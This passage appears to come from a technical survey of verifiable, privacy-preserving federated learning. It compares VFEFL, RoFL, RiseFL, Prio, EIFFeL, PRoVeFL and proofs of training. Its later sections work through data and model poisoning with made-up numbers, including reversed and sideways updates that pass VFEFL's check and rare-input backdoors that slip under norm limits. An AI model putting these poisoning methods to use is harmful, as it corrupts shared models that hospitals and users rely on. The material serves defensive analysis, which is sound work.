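### Decrypting the sum

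As in the scheme of Chotard and colleagues, the server applies the key with a pairing, written $e$. For parameter $j$, it computes

$$\frac{\prod_i e(C_{i,j},\, h^{y_i})}{e\big(u_j,\, h^{\sum_i s_i y_i}\big)} = e(w_j, h)^{\sum_i y_i x_{i,j}}$$

The top multiplies each client's encrypted parameter by its aggregation weight and adds up the results in the exponent. The bottom removes all the masks at once. In the example, the calculations are:

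- First parameter: 2 × 23 + 1 × 38 = 84, and 84 − 11 × 7 = 7.
- Second parameter: 2 × 28 + 1 × 44 = 100, and 100 − 11 × 9 = 1.

The server has recovered the correct sum, (7, 1). It then scales this sum down to the length of the baseline, which gives a new global model of about (4.43, 0.63).

In the real scheme, the server still has to recover each sum from its exponent, and Cai and colleagues use the baby-step giant-step method to do so. The base of the logarithm, $e(w_j, h)$, differs between parameters, so each parameter needs its own table. If the $w_j$ stay the same throughout training, the server can prepare the tables once and reuse them in every round.

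### When a check fails

If a ciphertext or key share fails its check, the server identifies the client and requests a new one. This also handles accidental errors, such as data corrupted on the way to the server.

Cai and colleagues do not describe a way to finish the round if a client keeps sending invalid data. As in the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the remaining clients would have to repeat the setup without that client. One malicious client can therefore delay training, though everyone will know which client is responsible.

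A harmful model can pass every check. Client 4 in the first example can do so by encrypting (−40, 10) correctly and announcing its true ratio of about −0.09. The server then gives its model a weight of zero. Client 3 can do the same with (400, −400) and receive a weight of 0.005. The proofs ensure that clients follow the protocol and report their ratios truthfully, while the aggregation rule alone determines how much influence each model gets.

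### What the server learns

The server sees only masked or committed values for each individual model, apart from the ratio.

| Stage | What the server learns |
|---|---|
| Setup | The sum of the clients' second-layer secrets |
| Ciphertext check | Each client's ratio $y_i$, including negative ones, and whether its proof is valid |
| Key-share check | Whether each key share matches the client's commitments and aggregation weight |
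| Key combination | A decryption key for this set of aggregation weights |
| Decryption | The weighted sum of the models |

The ratio reveals some information about a client's model, since it depends on the model's length and its angle to the baseline. If the baseline is (4, 0) and a client announces a ratio of 0.8, its model must lie on the circle whose diameter runs from (0, 0) to (5, 0). The model (4, 2) is on this circle, but so are (4, −2) and infinitely many others. For a model with a million parameters, the ratio gives one equation in a million unknowns. Cai and colleagues consider this a negligible threat because known reconstruction attacks can't recover a model from so little information, and they note that BSR-FL reveals cosine similarities too.

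Their argument is reasonable for a single ratio if the server sends out a genuine baseline model. A dishonest server could instead send a vector that singles out one parameter, which is also a risk in SAMFL.

The decrypted sums may reveal much more. Each client uploads its key share with its ciphertexts, before it knows the other clients' weights, so it can't refuse a dangerous combination. If every client but one has a weight of zero, the sum is that client's model multiplied by a number the server knows. VFEFL also has the problem described earlier for schemes with fixed secrets and changing weights. Nothing ties the combined key to one round, so the server can use it on ciphertexts from other rounds.

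## How else can a server check contributions it cannot read?

VFEFL needs only one server, but it can't finish a round unless every client cooperates. Other designs avoid this problem by relying on, for example, a majority of honest clients, a second server run by an independent organisation, or special hardware. They check different things, from the size of an update to the software that produced it.

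### Proofs added to secure aggregation

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built a version of secure aggregation in which each client proves that its hidden update is small. For each parameter's change $w$ and mask $r$, the client sends two values:

$$\big(g^{w}h^{r},\ g^{r}\big)$$

The first is a commitment, so the client can attach a range proof to it. Much as in ordinary secure aggregation, the server learns only the total of the masks, even if some clients drop out. The server multiplies all the commitments together, removes the total mask and searches for the small exponent that remains. For 262,000 parameters, this search took 0.39 seconds.

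The server uses the second value to detect clients that lie about their masks. If the product of all the $g^r$ doesn't match the total mask, at least one client has cheated, but the server can't tell which, so it abandons the round and starts again with other clients. A failed range proof identifies the client, so the server discards that client's update.

RoFL can limit either each parameter separately or the length of the whole update. To show that the length is within the limit, the client also commits to the square of each parameter and proves that the sum of the squares is small enough. The client still needs a range proof for every parameter because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped around at 10,000, a parameter of 100 would have a square of 0, and a huge update could appear to have length zero.

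The server has to choose a sensible limit on the length of updates it can't see. One option is to ask each client for the length of its update and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. The clients don't have to prove their answers, since the median stays reasonable as long as most clients are honest.

For 262,000 parameters, creating the proofs took about 155 seconds on a powerful machine and about 500 on a weaker one. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client. Lycklama and colleagues cut these times by checking only a random sample of the parameters, which the server picks after the clients have committed to their updates. If 0.5% of an update's parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them only once in 100 million attempts. Sampling reduced the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. But it works only for the limit on individual parameters, not the limit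 on their sum of squares, because a single unchecked parameter could make that sum wrap around.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) also extends secure aggregation with checks on clients' inputs. With 250,000 parameters, each client needs under 80 seconds of computation. The version that can finish despite malicious clients needs more rounds of messages as the number of clients grows. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to three rounds, however many clients take part.

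### Measuring an update from random directions

RoFL is slow mainly because it needs so many range proofs. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RiseFL, a system that checks an update's length with far fewer. RiseFL takes the inner product of the update with each of several thousand random vectors. If the entries of each vector are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the squared inner product equals, on average, the squared length of the update.

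Take the update (3, 4), which has a squared length of 25, and four random vectors.

| Random vector | Inner product with (3, 4) | Square |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.2) | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| (−1.1, 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| (0.5, 1.3) | 6.7 | 44.89 |
| (−1.4, −0.8) | −7.4 | 54.76 |

The squares average 25.2. With only four vectors, such a close match is mostly luck, but with thousands it is almost certain. The client therefore has to prove only that

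$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \langle a_t, u\rangle^2 \;\le\; \gamma B^2$$

where $u$ is the update, the $a_t$ are the $k$ random vectors, and $B$ is the longest length allowed. The number $\gamma$ is somewhat larger than $k$, so that an honest client fails by bad luck with a probability of only about $2^{-128}$.

This margin also helps malicious clients a little. With 4,000 vectors, an update 15% over the limit would pass about half the time, but one 30% over would almost never pass. For a model with a million parameters, the client needs range proofs for about 4,000 inner products instead of every parameter.

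A training round has four steps:

1. Each client picks a new secret $r$ and commits to each parameter $u_j$ of its update as $g^{u_j} w_j^{\,r}$, where $w_j$ is a public group element for that position. It also splits $r$ into shares and sends one to each of the other clients, encrypted, through the server.
2. The server announces a random number. Everyone hashes it together with the clients' public keys and uses the result to generate the same random vectors.
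3. Each client computes its inner products, commits to them and proves that they satisfy the inequality.
4. The server rejects the clients whose proofs fail and recovers the sum of the other updates.

The order matters because a client that knew the vectors in advance could design a long update with only small components along them. The hash stops the server from choosing a vector such as (1, 0, 0), which would test one parameter on its own.

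A client can't lie about its inner products either, because the server can compute commitments to them from the commitments in step 1:

$$\prod_j \big(g^{u_j} w_j^{\,r}\big)^{a_j} = g^{\langle a, u\rangle}\Big(\prod_j w_j^{\,a_j}\Big)^{r}$$

The shares let the server leave out a client without starting again. Suppose there are three clients, at most one of them malicious. Client 1 hides its secret, 4, in the line $4 + 2x$. Its shares are the heights of the line at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 6, 8 and 10. Client 2 hides its secret, 10, in the line $10 - 7x$, which gives the shares 3, −4 and −11. One share reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through one point can have any height at $x = 0$, but two shares determine the whole line.

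If client 3 fails its check, client 1 adds its shares from clients 1 and 2 and sends 6 + 3 = 9. Client 2 does the same and sends 8 − 4 = 4. The line through these two points starts at 14, the sum of the secrets 4 and 10. The server can use this total to unmask the sum of the two updates, but not either update alone, without needing anything from client 3.

Malicious clients may also send false shares or falsely accuse others of doing so. If at most $m$ clients are malicious, the server can safely exclude any client that accuses more than $m$ others or is accused by more than $m$ others. For each remaining accusation, the server asks the accused client to publish the disputed share and checks it. Even if every malicious client makes a false accusation, the published shares are too few to reveal the secret. Zhu and colleagues require a majority of clients to be honest, so a group of ten hospitals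 could include up to four malicious ones.

### Splitting contributions between servers

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017, splits each contribution between two or more servers. To send the number 100, a client might send 6,431 to one server and 3,669 to the other. The parts add up to 10,100, which becomes 100 because the arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, but each part alone looks random. Each server adds up the parts it receives from all the clients, and adding the servers' totals in the same way gives the true sum.

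The servers can also check a rule without seeing the number. The client writes the rule as a series of additions and multiplications and proves that it did every multiplication correctly. Suppose the multiplications are 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. The client finds one polynomial that passes through the first factors, 2 and 4, and another that passes through the second factors, 3 and 5:

$$f(x) = 2x \qquad g(x) = 2x + 1 \qquad h(x) = f(x)\,g(x) = 4x^2 + 2x$$

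At $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, $h$ gives the two answers, 6 and 20. The client splits $h$ between the servers, which then test all the multiplications at once by comparing both sides at a random point. At $x = 10$, one side is 20 × 21 = 420, and $h$ also gives 420. A client that claims 4 × 5 = 30 has to use a different $h$, such as $24x - 18$, which gives 222 instead. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than two points, so a cheater is very unlikely to pass when the server picks the point from a huge range of numbers. Each server works only with its own parts of the polynomials, so neither learns the client's data.

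Prio protects clients' privacy as long as one server is honest, but its check is reliable only if all the servers are. Clients don't depend on one another, so a client that drops out or fails the check can't delay the rest.

The Internet Engineering Task Force's research arm is preparing a standard for this type of system, which it calls verifiable distributed aggregation functions. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026), still a draft at version 22 in August 2026, specifies Prio3 for general totals and Poplar1 for finding values that many users share. Apple and Google used Prio during the COVID-19 pandemic to collect statistics from their exposure-notification apps, though such statistics are far smaller than a model.

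ELSA, a 2023 system designed for federated learning, also uses two servers, limits the length of each update and protects privacy even if one server breaks the protocol.

The main difficulty is finding someone to run a second server. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *EIFFeL* that if Meta trains a model on its users' data, an independent organisation would have to do as much work as Meta for a model it may not want. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled with such arrangements even when a non-profit was available to run the other server. The objection is weaker for a group of hospitals, since two of them could run the servers and both would want the model. Those two would still have to convince the others that they weren't colluding.

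EIFFeL uses Prio's method with only one server by having the clients check one another. Each client splits its update and proof among all the others, using curves that work like the lines in RiseFL. Some clients may lie about their checks, so the server uses error correction to recover the right result from their answers. This works if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious, which means at most two of ten hospitals or 32 of 100 phones.

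EIFFeL can enforce any rule built from additions and multiplications with public numbers, so it can check more than the size of an update. It also removes malicious clients and finishes the round. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider this essential, because one malicious client can block training indefinitely if the server can only detect bad input and stop. If the server wrongly excludes an honest client, that client can prove it from the public record, and the others then stop the protocol.

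The drawback is that each client has to process a share of every other client's update, so the work per client grows with the number of clients as well as the size of the model.

### Robust rules on encrypted updates

None of these systems can easily run Krum or the trimmed mean, which compare clients with one another. Homomorphic encryption can compute the distances between updates, but comparing the encrypted distances is slow. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by decrypting the distances multiplied by a random factor. Each client multiplies its update by the same encrypted random number $r$. Two or more servers share the decryption key. They compute the distances under encryption and decrypt them together, which gives the true squared distances multiplied by $r^2$.

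Krum uses only the order of the scores, which the disguise doesn't change. In the earlier example with five clients, the Krum scores were 7, 3, 6, 38 and 2,513. If $r$ is 7, the servers see 343, 147, 294, 1,862 and 123,137, and client B still has the lowest score.

Kasyap and colleagues also applied the method to the trimmed mean and FLTrust. The servers check one another's work, and an honest server that finds an error refuses to help decrypt. The amount of data sent depends heavily on the aggregation rule. With 200 clients and 100,000 parameters, Krum required 26 GB of communication and FLTrust about 0.5 GB. With ten clients, Krum required only 0.11 GB, which a group of hospitals could easily handle.

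However, the published protocol appears to have a serious privacy flaw. To let the servers check one another, each client publishes $g^{u}$ for every parameter $u$ of its update, using a public $g$ and no random number. Kasyap and colleagues argue that the discrete logarithm problem keeps $u$ secret, but if the parameters are 16-bit whole numbers, anyone can find $u$ by trying all 65,536 values. A randomised commitment like RoFL's would prevent this, but the servers' checks would have to change too.

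The FLTrust version leaks information in another way. The servers decrypt each client's parameters multiplied by $r$ and by the server's own update, which they know. Dividing by that update leaves the client's whole update multiplied by $r$, so the servers learn its exact direction and $r$ hides only its length. The scheme adds a small random amount to each disguised value, but this amount must be too small to change the order of the clients, so it hides little. In this version, a client may also supply the length of its own update, and the published checks don't cover that number. The servers can compute the length themselves instead.

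### Hardware that vouches for the client

Trusted hardware lets a server check how a client produced its update rather than the update itself. Some processors have a protected area that the computer's owner can't tamper with. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program ran there.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo and Paverd, 2024) uses such statements to document every step of training, including how a client prepared its data. The full design needs small changes to the processor's built-in software, which only the manufacturer can make. Guo and Paverd therefore tested a slightly less secure version on existing AMD server chips, where it added less than 12% overhead to training.

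*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) describes a similar system for ARM chips, the kind found in most phones. The protected area records the path the training program takes and the values of its most important variables. It signs this record along with the update and a fresh random number from the server, so a client can't reuse an old record. The server rejects updates whose records don't match the rules.

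Attestation can stop a client from inventing an update, whatever the size of the model, and it needs no range proofs. But it doesn't hide the update. In the ARM system, the client sends the update to the server along with the record, so hiding it would require secure aggregation or encryption as well. Everyone must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the protected area.

Google's newer aggregation protocol, which Gascón and Raykova describe, uses protected hardware to shield clients from the server but doesn't check what they send.

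### What the checks cost

The rows for Prio, ELSA and PRoVeFL in this table come from tests that Kasyap and colleagues ran on one machine. The other rows come from different machines and tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison of overhead.

| System | Parameters | Clients | Time | Data sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, length limit | 262,000 | Any | 157 s per client, plus 19–20 s on the server for each | 75 MB |
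| RoFL, sampled parameters | 262,000 | Any | 9 s per client, plus 3 s on the server for each | 51 MB |
| ACORN | 250,000 | – | Under 80 s per client | – |
| EIFFeL | 1,000 | 100 | 15 s per client | – |
| EIFFeL | 10,000 | 100 | 152 s per client | – |
| RiseFL | – | – | Up to 28 times faster than ACORN for the client | – |
| Prio | 500,000 | 200 | 78 s per client, 458 s per server | 262 MB |
| ELSA | 500,000 | 200 | 38 s per client, 31 s per server | 258 MB |
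| PRoVeFL | 500,000 | 200 | 0.7 s per client, 3.5 s per server | 20 MB |
| ExclaveFL | – | – | Less than 12% added to training | – |

The EIFFeL figures come from Zhu and colleagues, who also report that RiseFL's clients were up to 53 times faster than RoFL's and up to 164 times faster than EIFFeL's. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who developed EIFFeL, report a much better result for it: 2.4 seconds per round for a digit classifier with 100 clients. Their proposed techniques include compressing updates before checking them, which may explain part of the difference.

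PRoVeFL's large advantage over Prio and ELSA applies to a simple limit on each parameter, since ELSA doesn't support more complex rules. Each ELSA server also had to send 12.8 GB, compared with 10 MB for each PRoVeFL server. But a secure version of PRoVeFL would need randomised commitments, which would probably make it slower.

Kasyap and colleagues also list 2,229 seconds for RoFL with 273,000 parameters, compared with less than one second for PRoVeFL. The RoFL figure equals the 2,250-second round time that Lycklama and colleagues published, minus the 21 seconds that ordinary secure aggregation took, so it seems to come from another machine. The published round time was itself an extrapolation. With sampling, RoFL needed only 131 seconds per round for this model with 48 clients, although that version limits each parameter instead of the update's length.

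### The trade-offs of functional encryption

The approaches differ at least as much in whom they trust and how they handle failures as in speed.

| System | Trust required | What it checks | If a client cheats or drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Enough honest clients | Size of the update | Continues, but restarts if the masks don't match |
| RiseFL | Most clients honest | Length of the update, approximately | Continues without the client |
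| EIFFeL | About two thirds of clients honest | Any rule made of additions and multiplications | Continues without the client |
| Prio | One honest server for privacy, all for the checks | Any rule made of additions and multiplications | Continues without the client |
| PRoVeFL | One honest server | Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust and others | Continues, with the rule limiting harmful updates |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer | The program that ran | Rejects the client's update |
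| VFEFL | A server that follows the protocol and two honest clients | The model's ratio to the baseline | Identifies the client but can't finish without it |

Functional encryption needs only one server, which is a clear advantage over Prio, ELSA and PRoVeFL. It also needs little interaction. After setup, a VFEFL client sends its model, key share and proofs together, while RiseFL takes three rounds of messages per training round and EIFFeL takes four. Prio and PRoVeFL need even less interaction from clients, because they don't require a joint setup with the other clients.

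Another advantage of VFEFL is that it can give each client its own aggregation weight. It can therefore reduce the influence of a model that points partly away from the baseline, whereas RoFL and RiseFL either accept an update in full or reject it. Schemes without functional encryption may eventually be able to do the same. In RiseFL, the server could raise each client's commitments to the power of its aggregation weight, and the clients could multiply their shares by the same weights before adding them up. The server would then recover a weighted sum, though each client would also have to prove that its weight was correct.

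In return, VFEFL gives up the ability to continue when a client disappears or refuses to cooperate. It also offers weaker protection against the server. RoFL, RiseFL and EIFFeL are designed to keep updates private even if the server breaks the protocol and colludes with some clients, while VFEFL assumes that the server is honest-but-curious. RiseFL's clients also pick a new secret in every round, which avoids VFEFL's problem of keys that work on ciphertexts from other rounds.

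## Does a valid proof mean an honest contribution?

A sound proof shows only that its statement is true. VFEFL's proofs cover a client's encryption, key share and ratio, but not how the client produced its model or what data it used. Cai and colleagues likewise define verifiability only as compliance with the protocol.

A client that flips its labels, then trains as usual and follows every step of the protocol, still produces valid proofs, so the aggregation rule is the only safeguard.

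Other systems have the same gap. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), each client proves a score for how similar its model is to a benchmark model, and the server uses these scores to select clients. The proof guarantees that the score is correct, but a model with a good score can still be harmful. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that practical systems favour simple statements because clients have to compute the proofs.

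### Harmful models that VFEFL would accept

VFEFL compares whole models, while FLTrust compares updates. The following example shows why this difference matters. It is an original calculation that applies VFEFL's rule to made-up numbers, not a result from Cai and colleagues.

Suppose the global model is (10, 0). The server trains it on the root dataset and gets the baseline (10.5, 0.5), and the honest clients get the same result. Both parameters should therefore rise by 0.5. An attacker reverses this update and sends (9.5, −0.5). Its aggregation weight is

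$$y = \frac{9.5 \times 10.5 + (-0.5) \times 0.5}{9.5^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{99.5}{90.5} \approx 1.10$$

An honest client that matches the baseline gets only 1.00. The rule misses the attack because both models consist mostly of the 10 they inherited from the global model, so they are less than 6 degrees apart even though the updates point in opposite directions. The attacker needs no data, since it can calculate the reversed update from the global model and the baseline, which the server sends to every client.

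If two of ten hospitals do this, the new global model is about (10.51, 0.29). The second parameter rises by 0.29 instead of 0.5, so VFEFL does no better on this parameter than a plain average, which would give 0.30. The first parameter still rises by the full amount, but only because the server rescales the sum to the baseline's length.

FLTrust would give the attacker a trust score of zero, because the cosine between the two updates is −1. VFEFL could also catch this attack if clients encrypted their updates and proved the ratio to the server's update. The same proof would work, though clients would need to round their numbers more finely, because updates are usually much smaller than models. The table shows how this change would affect three attacks.

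| Client | Local model | Update | Weight if comparing models | Weight if comparing updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (10.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reverses the update | (9.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.10 | 0 |
| Pushes the model sideways | (5.5, −5) | (−4.5, −5) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Leaves the second parameter unchanged | (10.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sideways push is the most damaging. If one hospital in ten sends (5.5, −5), the second parameter falls to about −0.05 instead of rising to 0.5. The server can't detect this from the ratio, which is the same as an honest client's. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the global model can end up from the best possible model, but the limit doesn't rule this attack out, because it allows a distance of up to twice the best model's length.

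Comparing updates would stop the reversed update and the sideways push, but not the attacker that leaves the second parameter unchanged, because that attacker's update points partly in the right direction and gets full weight.

### Backdoors within a size limit

Limiting the length of each update, as RoFL and RiseFL do, would also stop the sideways push, whose update is more than nine times as long as an honest one. But the reversed update would pass, because it is exactly as long as an honest one. Several studies have tested how much harm attackers can do within such limits, mostly using backdoors.

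The first results were encouraging. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to misread 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. It knew the size limit on updates and stayed within it. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and barely affected normal accuracy, but a limit of 5 failed. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were smaller than 2, so the server had to set the limit fairly close to the normal range. The backdoor was also less effective when attackers controlled fewer than 1% of the clients. Sun and colleagues warned that better attacks within the limit might exist.

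*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) found such attacks by targeting rare inputs. Honest clients seldom have examples of these inputs, so their training does little to correct the model. In one test, attackers labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, they labelled 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. Controlling 0.5–1% of the clients was enough to plant these backdoors.

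Attackers who only changed their data and trained normally got past norm clipping but usually failed against Krum. But Krum also never selected honest clients who had correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes. Attackers who also adjusted their training to keep their updates small got past all five defences tested.

Testing the finished model may not reveal the backdoor either. Wang and colleagues proved that checking a neural network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

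Lycklama and colleagues compared backdoors on common and rare inputs when they developed RoFL. One malicious client took part in every round, and no update could be longer than 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. On common inputs, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 10%. On rare inputs, it reached 50% after 75 rounds with handwritten digits and after 500 rounds with CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding a pattern of pixels to common images turned them into rare inputs and made those attacks succeed too.

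They attribute this to how models learn. A model must memorise some rare examples to work well for unusual clients, and it memorises false ones in the same way. The attacker can follow the protocol and needs only bad data, so a proof that the update is small doesn't help.

The results also depend on the task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a size limit reduced a backdoor's success on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%. On three tasks with Reddit comments, however, the backdoors still succeeded 60–70% of the time. Servers can tighten the limit and add noise, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that settings strict enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced the model's normal accuracy.

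Norm limits have done no better in newer studies. Norm clipping gave almost no protection against targeted attacks in a large 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, and the untargeted PoisonedFL attack made a digit classifier useless despite norm bounding.

### The cost to the attacker

Limits on update size can still be worthwhile if they make attacks much harder. Without a limit, one malicious client can plant a backdoor in a single round through model replacement. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, a suitable limit stopped this attack, even when the attacker adapted to it.

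With a limit, the attacker has to take part in many rounds. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that this requires control of more than 1% of the clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system. In a system with a million phones, 1% is 10,000 phones, which would cost $250,000 at Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of $25 each. Without a limit, one $25 phone could be enough if the server ever selected it. Wang and colleagues' attacks needed as little as 0.5% of the clients, which would still cost $125,000 in the same system.

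This argument is much weaker for hospitals. A hospital normally takes part in every round, so a malicious one can repeat its attack without extra effort. In a group of ten, it would also make up a tenth of the participants, compared with one-thirtieth in each round of Lycklama and colleagues' test with digits. Hospitals therefore have to rely more on knowing and trusting one another.

A limit on each client also achieves little if one attacker can pose as many clients. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests group signatures, which let clients sign their contributions without revealing who they are. Some versions still let the server tell when two contributions come from the same signer. But somebody has to check each client's identity before it joins, or an attacker can register many times.

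### Proving the training itself

A stronger approach is to require a proof of training, in which each client commits to its dataset and proves that it obtained its model by running an agreed learning algorithm on that dataset. The client would also have to prove that it encrypted this same model.

Suppose a hospital trains a model with one parameter, $w$, to predict how many days a patient will stay. The model multiplies a measurement $x$ by $w$, and the patient's true stay is $y$ days. One training step is

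$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 0.1\,(w x - y)\,x$$

This formula contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so a client can prove that it calculated the result correctly. If $w = 1$, $x = 2$ and the patient stayed 6 days, the new parameter is 1.8. If the hospital falsely records a stay of 0 days, the same calculation gives 0.6. The hospital can produce a valid proof for either result, because a commitment stops it from changing its data later but doesn't show that the data were true.

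If the hospital can enter any number, it can choose the update. A stay of −2 days gives 0.2, the exact reverse of the honest update. A rule against negative stays would block this entry, but not the false 0. False data that produce a chosen update are probably harder to find in a large network.

One partial solution is to have someone else vouch for the data. A laboratory could sign each test result, and the hospital could prove that it trained only on signed results. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models by linking the proof of training to the data's origin. Signatures can stop the hospital from inventing or altering records, but everyone then has to trust the laboratory. The hospital could also still bias the model by leaving out some genuine records. The approach wouldn't work for much of what people type on their phones, because nobody else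 could vouch for it.

Even with these limits, a proof of training would stop clients from sending invented models. It would block attacks such as MPAF and PoisonedFL in their current form, because their fake clients don't train. It may add less protection against backdoors. When Lycklama and colleagues limited the size of updates, attackers who only changed their data were at least 60% as successful at planting backdoors on common inputs as attackers who could send any update within the limit.

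The time needed to generate such proofs varies widely. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second for one training step of a network with 10 million parameters. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that another system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes for one step of the image classifier VGG-11. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that Kaizen used a simplified VGG-11, also with 10 million parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to proving time, partly because image classifiers like VGG-11 use each parameter many times per image.

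VeriLoRA proves language-model training steps that use LoRA. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

| System | One training step | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | Network with 10 million parameters, 64 examples | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11 with 10 million parameters, 16 examples | About 15 minutes |
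| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA, text of 2,048 tokens | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA, models with 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |

A hospital with 10,000 images needs 625 steps of 16 images to process them all once. At Kaizen's speed, proving those steps would take six and a half days in every round. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a round of 100 LoRA steps would take between three and seven hours. A hospital might accept that delay, but VeriLoRA ran on a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, so phones could not produce these proofs. Checking the proofs is much easier. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop checked the proof for one step in about 8 milliseconds.

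Liang and colleagues consider that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical, so they propose testing the finished model instead. The trainer commits to its model before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves how well the committed model performs on those texts. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long the training lasted.

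*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) applies a related approach to federated learning by having each client prove its model's results on ten test examples. With one small text model, this takes about 44 seconds on a graphics processor. Such tests can expose a model that performs badly in general, but they are likely to miss a backdoor that affects only rare inputs. If a backdoor affects one input in a thousand, ten random test examples have only about a 1% chance of including an affected input.
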